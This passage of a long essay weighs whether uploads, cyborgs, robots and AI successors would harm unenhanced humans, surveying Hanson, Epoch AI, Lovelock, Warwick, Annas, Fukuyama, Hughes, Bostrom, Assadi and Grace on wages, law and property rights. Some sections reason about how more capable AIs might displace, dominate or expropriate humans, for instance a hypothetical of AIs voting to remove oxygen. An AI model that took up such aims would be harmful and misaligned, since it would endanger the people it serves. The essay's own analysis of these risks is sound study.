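In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason why the urge to expand might come back. He imagines a future in which uploads arrive before anyone knows how to write an equally intelligent program. Most uploads might not want copies of themselves working for low pay, but the few who didn't mind would make many more copies than the rest, and before long most uploads would be copies of those few. This kind of selection can work without genes as long as copies resemble their originals, and uploads would pass on their values more reliably than parents do. Hanson expects it to favour values that earn the best long-term return on investment, including investment in new copies.

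Ćirković could therefore be right that biological motives would disappear but wrong that growth would stop. A city-state might prevent growth by limiting how often its members copied themselves, and he says that an advanced civilisation would willingly impose some limits on its own expansion. He also mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might restrain neighbours that planned to build an empire. Somebody would have to keep enforcing the limits in either case.

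The city-state model poses a more immediate problem for unenhanced humans. The advanced civilisations Ćirković describes use all the energy of their home planetary system, which for posthumans would be the solar system. He worries that colonists would harm life on other worlds, and says that a city-state civilisation avoids this dilemma. But humans live in the home system, so a civilisation that stayed there and made careful use of every nearby resource could be worse for them than an empire most of whose members had left.

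However, a civilisation might be able to spare humans with very little sacrifice, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and the civilisation could capture all the rest. Even a faint wish for humans to survive might be enough for it to leave the Earth its sunlight. Beings with no such wish would have a small reason to take that light, since it supplies thousands of times the energy humanity now uses.

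### Trade with workers who can be copied

Trade might give posthumans a practical reason to keep humans around. Economists argue, based on comparative advantage, that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party does.

Suppose a human can make either one shirt or one lamp in an hour, while an enhanced worker can make either 1,000 shirts or 10,000 lamps. The enhanced worker gives up ten lamps for each shirt it makes, while the human gives up only one. If they trade at five lamps for a shirt, the human gets five lamps for an hour's work instead of one, and the enhanced worker gets a shirt for five lamps instead of ten. Both are better off, so the enhanced worker has a reason to want the human alive and working.

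It is a small reason, because five lamps are worth 1.8 seconds of the enhanced worker's time. If the swap took two seconds to arrange, it wouldn't be worth making.

The example also assumes that enhanced workers' time is scarce. If they are uploads, anyone who wants more shirts can run another copy. Say a copy costs 100 credits an hour to run and makes 1,000 shirts in that time. Each shirt then costs 0.1 credits, leaving out the cloth, and nobody will pay a human much more than that for one. The human makes one shirt an hour, and so earns at most about 0.1 credits an hour.

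Comparative advantage still holds here. A lamp now costs 0.01 credits, so the human does better to make shirts, and an hour's work buys ten lamps, which is more than before. If land is plentiful and copies farm it cheaply, the one credit that a human earns in a ten-hour day might also buy plenty to eat. But if people could use the land for solar panels and computers, farmers would have to outbid them for it. If a day's food then cost five credits, the price of running a copy for three minutes, the human would have to work fifty hours to buy it.

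Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the argument more generally. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means here a technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, but the reasoning would fit any worker who could be copied cheaply. Let output depend on labour L, capital K, land W and the level of technology A:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

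In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land stays fixed, the wage falls to n^(−c) times its original level. If c were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital would halve the wage.

Better technology could make up for this, since doubling A would bring the wage back to where it was. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson also expects human wages to rise at first, while computers do only the few jobs that suit them best. He thinks wages may fall once computers do most jobs. Epoch AI accepts that wages could rise for many years but argues that technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarce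 land and energy would push wages down. In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below what a human needs to live, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. If workers can be copied, wages can fall as low as the cost of running a copy.

Epoch AI gives a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. It acknowledges that these figures are guesses, and they take into account laws that protect human workers and customers who would rather hire a human. The worked example and the formula show only that trade doesn't guarantee a living wage.

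Hanson expects uploading to lower wages for both uploads and ordinary humans but to raise total wealth, so people with shares and property could stop working and still get richer. He therefore advises readers to diversify their savings. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan restates Hanson's view as a future in which humans live well above subsistence while a far larger number of machines earn only enough to keep running.

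That future could be comfortable, but trade would do less to keep it peaceful. As Chu says, fighting makes sense only when grabbing is easier than trading. Killing humans who have valuable skills destroys what they have to sell, but if their labour is almost worthless and they own valuable land, an attacker could kill them and keep the land. Humans who lived off their property would therefore need posthumans to respect it, which depends more on law and force than on gains from trade.

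Hanson also disagrees with Chu about separation. Like Humanity+, he uses the example of short and tall people, but he attributes the peace between them partly to friendship, and he observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart. So he advises against banishing uploads to space or the seas, which are among the places where Chu thinks the new beings should go. Distance reduces competition for land, but it also removes the friendships and shared institutions that might stop a quarrel from becoming a war. Such friendships are easier to imagine with the roughly human uploads Hanson has in mind than with beings as far above humans as Chu expects.

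### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, a British scientist, thought that humans and their successors would be allies because both would need the Earth to stay cool. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings work together as a single system that keeps the planet habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), the successors are electronic cyborgs that design and build themselves. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract adapted from the book for Nautilus, he writes that "Gaia will keep the peace" and that the two sides will not go to war because they need each other.

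Lovelock thought cyborgs would protect organic life partly to protect themselves, because they would need it to keep the planet cool. According to Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, he held that neither humans nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures much above 50 degrees Celsius. Living things help keep the planet below that. In an example the NZ Herald reports, he compares a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. Sea life helps cool the oceans in a similar way, and he thought electronic life could not do this cooling alone.

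But trees and sea life do the cooling in these examples, and a planet with forests and no people would be just as cool. Lovelock told *Science Focus* that humans contribute more through their intelligence than their metabolism, but he expected cyborgs to be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than humans. He also thought that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans, as Kew Gardens exhibits plants, but a collection needs only a few specimens. His argument gives cyborgs a reason to preserve a world in which humans could live, but hardly any reason to preserve the humans themselves.

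Lovelock did not expect even that need to last. In the Nautilus extract he says cyborgs will need organic life "initially at least", and he hopes humans will have a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. Powell reports his suggestion that cyborgs might cool the Earth by covering large areas with mirrors, which would make trees less necessary. Later they might replace plants with electronic equivalents that generate power, and oxygen levels would fall. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock writes, and he doubts that cyborgs would mourn humans any more than humans mourn their own ancestor species.

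He found this prospect sad but also a reason for pride, since humans would have passed on the ability to understand the universe. This may not reassure people worried about their grandchildren's safety. On his account, cyborgs would protect the living world out of self-interest, for as long as it was the best cooling system they had.

### Successors who may not share love or justice

Chu concedes that once the gap between posthumans and humans is as wide as the one between humans and ants, posthumans may no longer share the values that people call love, freedom, happiness, justice and faith. He thinks that something in these values reaches beyond humanity and is likely to survive, but that a large part is specific to humans and mainly serves to counterbalance and overcome animal instincts. Beings without those instincts might have no use for that part. So the change that removed the urge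 to kill might also remove some of love and justice.

Indifferent posthumans would have no reason either to harm humans or to avoid harming them. People who lay the foundations of a house may kill the ants underneath without having anything against them. Chu gives fairly good grounds for expecting that very advanced beings would not hunt humans down, because they would have no use for human food, mates or labour. He gives much weaker grounds for expecting them to avoid harming humans while pursuing other aims.

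His case also concerns what most successors would be like. He thinks designs that kept human instincts would probably fail, but a failed design could still do great damage before it disappeared. And if posthumans did come to want something that humans had, even briefly, the argument gives no other reason for them to hold back. Someone who accepted the whole argument should expect indifference from distant successors, and would have no reason to expect them to send food in a famine or ask before dimming the sunlight.

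## The view that they would treat humans as humans treat animals

Chu expects a very wide gap between posthumans and humans to keep the two out of each other's way. Kevin Warwick expects a similar gap to leave humans in the position of livestock. He points to how people treat less intelligent animals and sees no reason why beings who had surpassed humans should behave any better. Three legal scholars reached an equally pessimistic forecast by different reasoning and proposed making it an international crime to create such beings.

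### Why cyborgs might not heed humans

Warwick bases his argument on the claim that a brain joined to a machine network has a different basis for thought, and so for morals, from an ordinary human brain. He asks whether people with such brains could keep traditional human morals, and whether it is acceptable for them to give up their individuality and become nodes on an intelligent machine network. He considers speech slow and imprecise for moving thoughts between brains, so anyone outside the network would have trouble being heard.

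He also believes, according to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, that intelligence enabled humans to dominate other species, and that a more intelligent breed could then dominate humans. He sees no point in expecting cyborgs to do a deal with humans, according to Boran's *Where man and machine will meet*. "Why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" he asks.

Warwick had already raised this question about robots. *Upgrading Humans* (Sawday, 2008) quotes his *March of the Machines* (1997), which asks why machines far more intelligent than people should listen to anyone who tries to bargain with them. In a 1998 book quoted in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), the machines of 2050 keep many humans as general labourers because humans can follow simple orders. The argument fits cyborgs less well, because a cyborg of the kind Warwick describes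 would be a human being until the operation, while a robot might never have had anything in common with humans.

His confidence in this view has varied. The abstract of *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* mentions only a potential for cyborgs to act against humanity's interests. By 2008, according to Scientific American's *Self-Styled Cyborg Dreams of Outwitting Superintelligent Machines*, he was predicting that people who refused implants would be a subspecies, "just like we have cows now". He advises people to upgrade to avoid this. In 2016 he asked whether transhumans would regard humans much as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees, but left the question open.

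Cerqui and Warwick (2008) give the argument at greater length in *Re-Designing Humankind*. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, agrees with Warwick that *Homo sapiens* could disappear but, unlike him, wants humans to preserve themselves as a species. Cerqui and Warwick ask the reader to imagine belonging to the new breed at a time when many humans are still around, resent having lost their position, and are doing all they can to destroy the newcomers. They ask why the new breed would be nice to such people, when leaving them any power would be dangerous.

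Cerqui and Warwick admit that humans can hardly guess what more intelligent beings would do. They base their best guess on how humans treat apes and other animals. People shoot them, cage them, destroy their habitats and turn their bodies into food or glue, though a few fare better as pets. Humans do this even though apes don't form gangs to hunt them, so more intelligent beings that humans had attacked would have more cause to be harsh. Cerqui and Warwick conclude that such beings would want to dominate humans physically and mentally.

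This view combines two arguments, one from self-defence and one from contempt, that are hard to reconcile. Humans who could endanger the new breed would have some bargaining power, because the new breed would benefit from peace with them. If humans were as harmless as cows, the new breed would have nothing to defend itself against. Warwick could reply that humans would be dangerous at first and helpless later, but then the motive of self-defence would fade along with the danger.

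The argument from contempt also proves less than it seems to. Cerqui and Warwick ask whether humans elect chimpanzees to government or follow their orders, and remark that an orangutan would be an embarrassing Prime Minister. These examples give good reason to think that humans would lose control over important decisions, but no reason to think that the new breed would hurt them, since a person can refuse to take orders from an orangutan without harming it.

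Warwick takes the contempt from Nietzsche, who wrote that man would be to the superman what the ape is to man, a laughing stock or an embarrassment. *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman* points out that Nietzsche wanted to overturn ordinary values, whereas transhumanists mostly keep them and want long, healthy lives and deep relationships. People who became cyborgs for those reasons would have to lose much of their outlook before they shared Nietzsche's.

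### What Warwick's implants did

Warwick has tested a small part of what he predicts on himself. In August 1998 a doctor implanted a 22-millimetre capsule in his upper left arm, containing a chip that transmitted an identifying number by radio. For nine days the signal opened doors, turned on lights and triggered a spoken greeting for him at the University of Reading. His critics pointed out that a smartcard could have done the same.

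Warwick's next implant connected with his nerves. In *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, he describes a two-hour operation in March 2002 in which surgeons fixed an array of 100 electrodes, four millimetres square, into a nerve in his left arm, where it stayed for 96 days. Ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap sent pulses to the nerve, which came faster as an object got nearer. His brain needed several weeks to recognise the signals accurately, but after that he learned to use the new sense in five or six minutes. He could then walk blindfold through a cluttered laboratory, though more slowly than usual.

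According to Scientific American, he used the same implant in New York to move a robot hand in Reading, 3,400 miles away. His wife had a similar implant, and his nervous system received a pulse whenever she moved her hand.

These experiments extended one man's senses and reach. They give no evidence about the morals of an enhanced mind, because the electrodes were in his forearm and carried simple signals to and from a brain that was still entirely human. None of the tests he describes measured how he felt about other people.

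*Cyborgs r us* (2004), a conference paper, suggests that later implants need not change people much either, because people could carry or wear most of the useful tools and would have little need to build them into the body. This is a fair reply when the implant is a stronger limb or an internet connection, but it is weaker against a network that joined people's thinking together, if anyone could build one.

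Children would not inherit an implant. Cerqui and Warwick mention the writer J.-M. Mandosio, who considers cyborgs less dangerous than genetically altered people for this reason and because implants are reversible. Cerqui and Warwick reject the contrast, since they think all these technologies serve a single project of creating life. But inheritance matters to the comparison with animals. Unless somebody also changed their genes, the children of cyborgs would be born as ordinary humans, so every cyborg would have been unenhanced for a while, whereas humans have never been the animals they farm.

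### Making a new species a crime

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, are concerned with genetic changes that children would inherit. They expect that scientists who could clone people would soon try to make "better" children by altering the genes they copied. If this worked, parents would buy genetic advantages for their children as they now buy early education, and humanity might split into two species or subspecies, as Lee Silver had predicted in *Remaking Eden*. The new species would probably see ordinary humans as inferior, even as savages, and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first.

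Because of this risk of genocide, Annas and colleagues call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They propose a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, under which countries would outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose heritable genes had been intentionally changed. They want both acts to become international crimes. A ban would shift the burden of proof, since anyone who wanted to do either would first have to get the law changed. The treaty would not cover Warwick's cyborgs, because their implants do not alter genes.

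Annas and colleagues have other reasons for a ban. They think the experiments would be unsafe for the children, and that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity without a democratic decision by everyone affected. Those reasons would still apply if posthumans treated humans well. The forecast of genocide has weaker support. They cite Silver and the novels of Nancy Kress for the split into two species, and they dismiss the hope of equal access to enhancement because most of the world lacks even modern medical care.

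In an earlier article, *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, Annas (2000) looked for support in history and in Stapledon's novel. Cortés could excuse his conquest of the Aztecs because they practised human sacrifice and cannibalism. Stapledon's Seventh Men can fly, and they let their flightless children live to do the thinking and the work on the ground. The descendants of these children grow clever, take power and finally order that every winged infant be mutilated or killed. Annas concludes that people easily turn a difference into an excuse to discriminate, then to treat others as less than human, and then to kill them.

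The novel is not evidence, and the history supports a different conclusion, that keeping humanity a single species would not prevent genocide. People have done terrible things to one another without any biological gap between them. Cortés and the Aztecs belonged to the same species, as did Darwin and the people of Tierra del Fuego. Darwin recoiled from them in a passage that Sawday recalls when wondering whether transhumans will be disgusted by the last ordinary humans. The historical cases can't settle whether a real biological gap would make genocide more likely, because none of them involved one.

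The draft treaty also names the opposite danger, that ordinary people would deny rights to altered children. This danger would be more serious at first, since those children would be few and would grow up among ordinary adults stronger than themselves.

Mutual fear could still start a war that neither side wanted, even if neither despised the other. Suppose each side would lose 100 units of whatever it values if the other attacked first, and 20 if it attacked first itself. A side would then see attacking as worthwhile if it put its chance of being attacked above one in five. Each side would know that the other was making the same calculation, so both would raise their estimates of being attacked. The danger would shrink if a first strike could not succeed, or if the two sides had ways to reassure each other.

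### Whether equal rights need a shared nature

Annas and colleagues base human rights on membership of the human species. Francis Fukuyama argues similarly in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a biological equality that lets all human beings communicate and enter into moral relationships with one another. He argues that genetic change would destroy that equality. Hughes sets out Fukuyama's argument in *Beyond The Human Race* in order to attack it.

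This argument applies even if enhanced people are not cruel. If people owe each other equal treatment because they share a nature, then someone who no longer shared it could sincerely ask why they should respect ordinary humans' rights. Ordinary humans could ask the same about the rights of the enhanced.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, replies that Fukuyama has the history wrong, since people did not grant one another rights because they noticed they were biologically alike. In many places only white men with property had full rights at first, although everyone else was just as human. Others gained rights later, and Hughes thinks gorillas and cyborgs could too. He cites the Great Ape Project, which campaigns to protect apes from slavery and torture because of their mental abilities. He also doubts that posthumans would be unable to talk to humans or have moral relationships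 with them.

Hughes's history shows that a shared nature is not enough to secure equal rights, but not that it is unnecessary. Every successful extension of rights he mentions took place within a single species, and the campaign for ape rights has not yet succeeded. His argument about communication is stronger. The unenhanced people in Kurzweil's 2099 cannot follow their neighbours' conversation, but the neighbours could still speak simply to them, as adults do to small children. Adults have moral duties to small children, although they seldom let the children make the decisions.

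The basis of rights may matter less than Fukuyama supposes. If people have rights because they can suffer and make plans, unenhanced humans would keep theirs however much others changed. Posthumans might still violate those rights, as humans have often violated one another's.

### The argument as a set of premises

Warwick, Annas and colleagues, and Fukuyama start in different places, but together their arguments suggest a common form:

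1. Successors will be far more able than humans.
2. They will have lost their fellow feeling for humans.
3. Humans will have no power to resist them.
4. Therefore successors will mistreat humans.

| Premise | Warwick | Annas and colleagues | Fukuyama, as Hughes reports him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap in ability | Argues for it from implants, networks and machine intelligence | Assume it would follow if genetic improvement worked | Assumes changes large enough to end biological equality |
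| Loss of fellow feeling | Argues for it from the altered basis of thought | Expect it from a split into two species, with history and fiction as support | Argues that moral ties depend on a shared nature |
| No power to resist | Infers it from the gap in intelligence, though he expects humans to fight | Leave it open, since humans might strike first | Leaves it aside |

This view depends mostly on cyborgs losing their fellow feeling for humans, and the evidence that they would is weak. Gerdes, in *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, criticises Warwick for raising moral dilemmas without offering a framework for dealing with them. She suggests that fellow feeling might fade because people develop a common understanding of the good partly through having similar, vulnerable bodies, and cyborgs with very different bodies might find this harder. The worry is reasonable, but people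 also feel for animals whose bodies are very different from their own.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because beings who felt nothing for humans might still have no reason to harm them. Successors would also have to gain something by mistreating humans, or harm them as a side effect of other activities. The argument also assumes that nothing else would restrain the successors, but Bostrom and Humanity+ trust laws and institutions to do so.

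Cerqui and Warwick suggest that posthumans could gain safety from human attacks and a more comfortable life by treating humans this way. Annas and colleagues mention slavery, but beings who could copy their own workers would hardly need human slaves. Slightly enhanced people might well want human servants, but they would be close enough to humans in ability for humans to resist them, and many would still have unenhanced parents and friends.

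The conditions for mistreatment may not all hold at the same time. In the early stages, human labour would be worth taking, but the gap between posthumans and humans would be small and their old ties strong. Later, the gap might be enormous and the ties forgotten, but human labour would be nearly worthless. Land and energy would keep their value throughout, so humans would be more likely to be displaced than enslaved.

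### What the comparison with animals can show

Warwick's comparison seems to avoid these doubts, because humans already have great power over animals and often treat them terribly. But human treatment of animals varies widely. People raise pigs for bacon but take dogs to the vet, although pigs are by most accounts about as clever as dogs. They poison rats, and they pay rangers to protect rhinoceroses from poachers. Some of this protection is expensive, and the people who pay for it get little in return except knowing that the animals are alive.

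One of Cerqui and Warwick's own examples counts against them. They are amazed that people in the United Kingdom hunted foxes for fun "until recently". The hunting became illegal because enough people objected to it, while the gap in intelligence between humans and foxes stayed the same. So a gap in intelligence does not by itself determine how the less intelligent are treated.

Warwick's comparison of humans to cows and chimpanzees has the same problem, since it doesn't show which animal's fate humans would share. A cow's fate depends mostly on the demand for milk and beef. Chimpanzees have suffered from hunting, captivity and the loss of forests, but they also have campaigners who want them to have legal rights. Humans' fate would depend on whether posthumans wanted anything that humans had, whether they were fond of humans, and whether some posthumans would defend humans against the rest.

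Humans also differ from both animals in ways that might help them. They can complain, make promises and remember who broke them. Warwick doubts that cyborgs would listen, but humans could at least argue their case, which cows cannot do.

On this view, the range of possible outcomes for humans is not very comforting. Farm animals vastly outnumber pets, and even the animals that people love have little control over their lives. Wardens move elephants and cull deer for the good of the herd. A human who lived like a well-kept dog would have food, company and medical care, but no children unless the owner wanted them.

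## The view that laws and institutions would protect humans

Some writers think unenhanced humans should look to laws and institutions for protection, rather than depend on posthumans' kindness the way a pet dog depends on its owner's fondness. Kindness varies from person to person and can fade, whereas a working legal system also restrains people who aren't kind. A frail pensioner's neighbours may dislike her and want her house, but the police and the courts would stop them from taking it. If posthumans lived under such a system, humans could perhaps rely on them without knowing what any of them felt.

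### What Humanity+ expects institutions to do

In its FAQ, Humanity+ asks whether posthumans would threaten people who are not augmented. It answers that modern societies have created enforceable laws to stop one group from attacking another. It argues that these laws also work among people of unequal ability, since peaceful societies already include many people with weak bodies or limited minds, as well as others who are exceptionally strong or clever. Humanity+ thinks enhanced people would widen this range without necessarily tearing society apart.

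Humanity+ thinks writers like the story of two hostile species because it offers dramatic conflict. It counters that differently enhanced people would form a continuum, and gives the example of the tall majority that leaves the short minority alone.

The example of height is better than it looks, because a majority could pick its victims by any trait. Suppose a society let the majority rob anyone in the bottom tenth on any of twenty unrelated traits, such as height, eyesight or musical ability. About 88 per cent of people would be in the bottom tenth for at least one trait. Nearly everyone would therefore have a reason to oppose the practice, including most of those who would gain from the first robbery.

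Height is still a poor stand-in for enhancement. Being tall gives a person little power over others, and tall people don't organise as a group. Better memory, faster learning and a longer life would bring real power, and people who had bought them might share schools, employers and political interests. Enhancement could also concentrate the traits in the same people. If one group ranked highest on all twenty, its members would be safe from every robbery, and the same people would be robbed each time.

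Hughes, the transhumanist sociologist who disputed Fukuyama's history of rights, doubts that enhancement would give people a common identity. People with pacemakers, vaccinations or nose jobs feel at most a faint solidarity. He compares people who worry about posthumans to sixteenth-century peasants who imagine the twentieth century as a struggle between monarchists and "post-monarchists". Most people today could be called post-monarchists, but that doesn't affect how they choose their friends and enemies. Hughes may well be right about small changes. But a pacemaker doesn't help anyone run a bank or win an election, so we can infer little from it about how people with decisive advantages would behave.

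### How a continuum could break into clusters

Even if abilities were smoothly spread at first, they might not stay that way. Suppose family incomes range evenly from 50 to 200, and an enhancement that costs 110 raises the next generation's income by half. Only families that start above 110 could ever buy it, and they could buy it in every generation. After five generations, a family that started on 120 would have about 910, while a family that started on 100 would still have 100. No family would have an income between 110 and about 835.

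This result depends on the price staying high, children inheriting the benefit, and each enhancement helping to pay for the next. If the price halved every generation, the family on 100 could start buying one generation later, and after five generations the richer family would have only 1.8 times as much. The prices of many technologies fall, so cost alone might not divide people for long.

Falling prices would do less to help people who refused enhancement on principle. A direct link between brains, for example, would become more useful as more people joined it, so those who refused would fall further behind as their colleagues joined, even if the link were free. People could split into two groups with little overlap, one of which could not follow the other's conversation.

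Hughes treats access to enhancement as a political struggle, like the older one over universal healthcare. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he complains that libertarian transhumanists have little interest in building solidarity between posthumans and "normals". Humanity+ recommends preparing now by encouraging tolerance, building stable democratic constitutions and extending the rule of law to relations between countries. Both treat legal protection as something people would have to work for.

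### Equality under the law

Fukuyama feared that enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights. Hughes (2015), in *Posthumans and Democracy in Popular Culture*, quotes Fukuyama's warning that equality might be the "first victim" of transhumanism. Hughes also quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks that radically enhancing only some people could lead to a tyranny of posthumans over humans.

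Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, replies that liberal democracies claimed only that people were equal under the law, never that they were equally able. He sees no reason why people with enhanced capacities should not be equal under the law too. He argues that people would not deny moral status to a visitor from space who was conscious and capable of acting morally just because she lacked a human essence. If someone defined the human essence as the capacity for moral agency, a longer life or a better memory would not remove it.

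In his later paper on posthuman dignity, Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, in particular a right to basic respect, or a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. Posthumans might have more of this excellence without humans losing any of their right to respect. He therefore considers human and posthuman dignity compatible.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that equal rights would no longer make sense, but it doesn't show whether posthumans would respect those rights, which depends partly on power. John Danaher's *Citizen Cyborg: Agar on Democratic Transhumanism* (2011), a blog post on Agar's book *Humanity's End*, explains Fukuyama's view of why liberal states have lasted. They assume that people are morally equal, which has been easy to keep assuming because no group has a decisive advantage over the others. Radical enhancement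 could create such a group.

### Citizenship for persons

Hughes wants to base citizenship on being a person rather than on being human. Hughes (2006) traces this idea to John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being. On this view, a fetus or a brain-dead patient is human but not a person. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes (2004) calls his position democratic transhumanism and places it between Fukuyama's opposition to enhancement and the enthusiasm of people who want no limits on it.

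On this view, posthumans, unenhanced humans and thinking machines would all be persons, with rights and duties to one another. Posthumans would have to respect the rights and autonomy of unenhanced humans, Danaher reports, much as people now respect those of disabled people. If posthumans complied, unenhanced humans would be much better off than a well-kept dog.

Agar objects that laws and institutions might not protect humans. He leaves aside whether Hughes's principle is right and asks whether adopting it would change how posthumans behave. Slavery continued well after thinkers had rejected the case for it, and women still face oppression despite important legal victories. Agar concludes that if we have some reason to doubt that posthumans would behave well, that might be enough to reject radical enhancement. This standard is demanding, since there is some reason to doubt almost any large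 reform.

Hughes suggests that popular stories might help turn a principle into a habit. He argues that they shape political attitudes, and that posthumans in fiction have gradually changed from monsters into possible fellow citizens. In the *X-Men* comics, for example, some mutants defend ordinary humans against mutants who want to rule them. He also cites research on young *Harry Potter* readers in the United Kingdom and Italy, which found that the stories affected readers' empathy with immigrants, refugees and gay people more if they identified with Harry. But this research covered only humans' empathy with other humans, so it gives no direct evidence of how stories would affect posthumans' sympathies.

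A standard based on personhood can also exclude people. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) objects that infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities might not count as self-aware. It claims that Hughes would reduce them to a kind of property, with perhaps only a right not to suffer unnecessarily. The review is hostile, but it identifies a difficulty that unenhanced humans could face later, since whoever sets the threshold for personhood could set it above them.

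Ordinary adults would be safe if the threshold stayed at self-awareness. But Hughes, interviewed for the IEET, an institute he has directed, says the definition of a citizen will need to widen from "adult humans" to "competent persons". Competence depends on the task. Posthumans might decide that someone who couldn't understand their contracts wasn't competent to sign them, and appoint a well-meaning guardian for that person. Unenhanced humans would therefore want the law to set the threshold at an ability they have and make it very hard to raise.

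### Why the strong might respect the property of the weak

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploads, thinks people worry too much about their successors' values. He begins his post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) by describing how he asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

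Hanson compares both groups to someone choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant would not look for a nation of short, sickly people or choose one by its answers to a survey about values. A retiree would want familiar people, low prices and protection from robbery. Once robots were vastly more capable than humans, humans would be like retirees with savings but few skills to sell, and would mainly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to leave their property alone.

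Hanson's condition is that a single body of law governs robots' disputes both with one another and with humans. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a follow-up post, explains why this would help. Hanson argues there that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be next. A majority would have to organise itself before it could rob a group, which is difficult. Having done it once, it could do it again more easily, so each of its members would have more to fear. A group with friends and business partners throughout society would also hear of the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest another group to rob instead. If robots remain part of human society, Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees.

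He wrote this about robots, but the reasoning would fit any successors who own things and don't want to lose them.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Other Americans refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would suffer badly. Divided equally among all other Americans, Alaska's wealth would come to about 3,000 dollars each, a small gain compared with the risk to everyone's homes and pensions.

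The temptation to take human property would grow with the amount humans owned. Suppose successors took all of it and divided it in proportion to what each already had. If humans had owned 1 per cent of all wealth, each successor would become about 1 per cent richer, but would expect to lose overall if it thought the theft added more than one percentage point to its risk of losing everything later. If humans had owned half, each successor would double its wealth, and would expect to lose overall only if it thought the added risk was above 50 percentage points.

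Humans would own nearly everything at the start of the transition, so fear of setting a precedent would deter successors least in the early years. During that time, humans would have to rely more on still being strong enough to defend themselves. Later, their wealth might be such a small share of the total that it was hardly worth stealing.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also proposes tying later generations to the law through strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could use these contracts to save for their later years and to pay younger generations to preserve particular loyalties. Once a whole society depended on such contracts, descendants would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would fail too. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that machines, and every machine those machines built, would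 keep benign values. Hanson thinks contracts would be easier and safer than such proofs, though he admits they might not work in every scenario.

Humans could also lose everything without anyone breaking a contract. A commenter under Hanson's post imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and causes fires. The AIs would supply everyone who already needed oxygen for life and charge newcomers the market price. The commenter adds that hyperinflation could wipe out old savings. Each change could apply equally to everyone, so the majority would not feel that its own rights were at risk. Humans would need a constitution that ruled out such measures, but the same majority might have the power to amend it.

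### Laws that leave a group out

Hanson's argument depends on successors seeing robbery of humans as a precedent for robbing one another. Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines when they would. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to win over a majority in secret, and the people they approach have good reason to report them, since they could be punished for keeping quiet. The risk of being reported and the risk of being robbed next could both deter successors that lack human feelings.

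Grace points out that compassion may also help keep people peaceful. The safety of the elderly is therefore weak evidence that law would protect humans from beings without compassion. She thinks better evidence would come from groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. These groups seem to her to do worse than others but much better than they would without law, though she has not looked into it extensively.

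Grace worries most about an obvious line between groups. A plotter who proposes robbing people on the other side of such a line can expect support from everyone on his own side. His supporters may also treat the robbery as a special case, because if no other line in society is as clear, they have little reason to think they will be robbed next. Grace therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and human-machine combinations, with no single boundary between them and humans. The continuum that Humanity+ expects would protect humans in the same way. If it broke up, they would lose that protection as well as helpful neighbours.

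American slavery shows how long an obvious legal line between groups can last. Fortune (2015) describes the slave codes as a separate and very unequal body of law, which mostly treated slaves as property, with limited rights and limited protection, particularly from their owners. Meanwhile, free white people bought, sold and inherited under ordinary law for generations. They had little reason to fear being enslaved next, because the law drew the line by race.

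Assadi supports his argument with War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops, the economy collapsed, and Lenin abandoned the policy. But it threatened almost everyone who produced anything, so it shows only that taking from nearly everybody ruins an economy. Slavery shows that a ruling group can deny property rights to one class while its members still trust one another to respect theirs.

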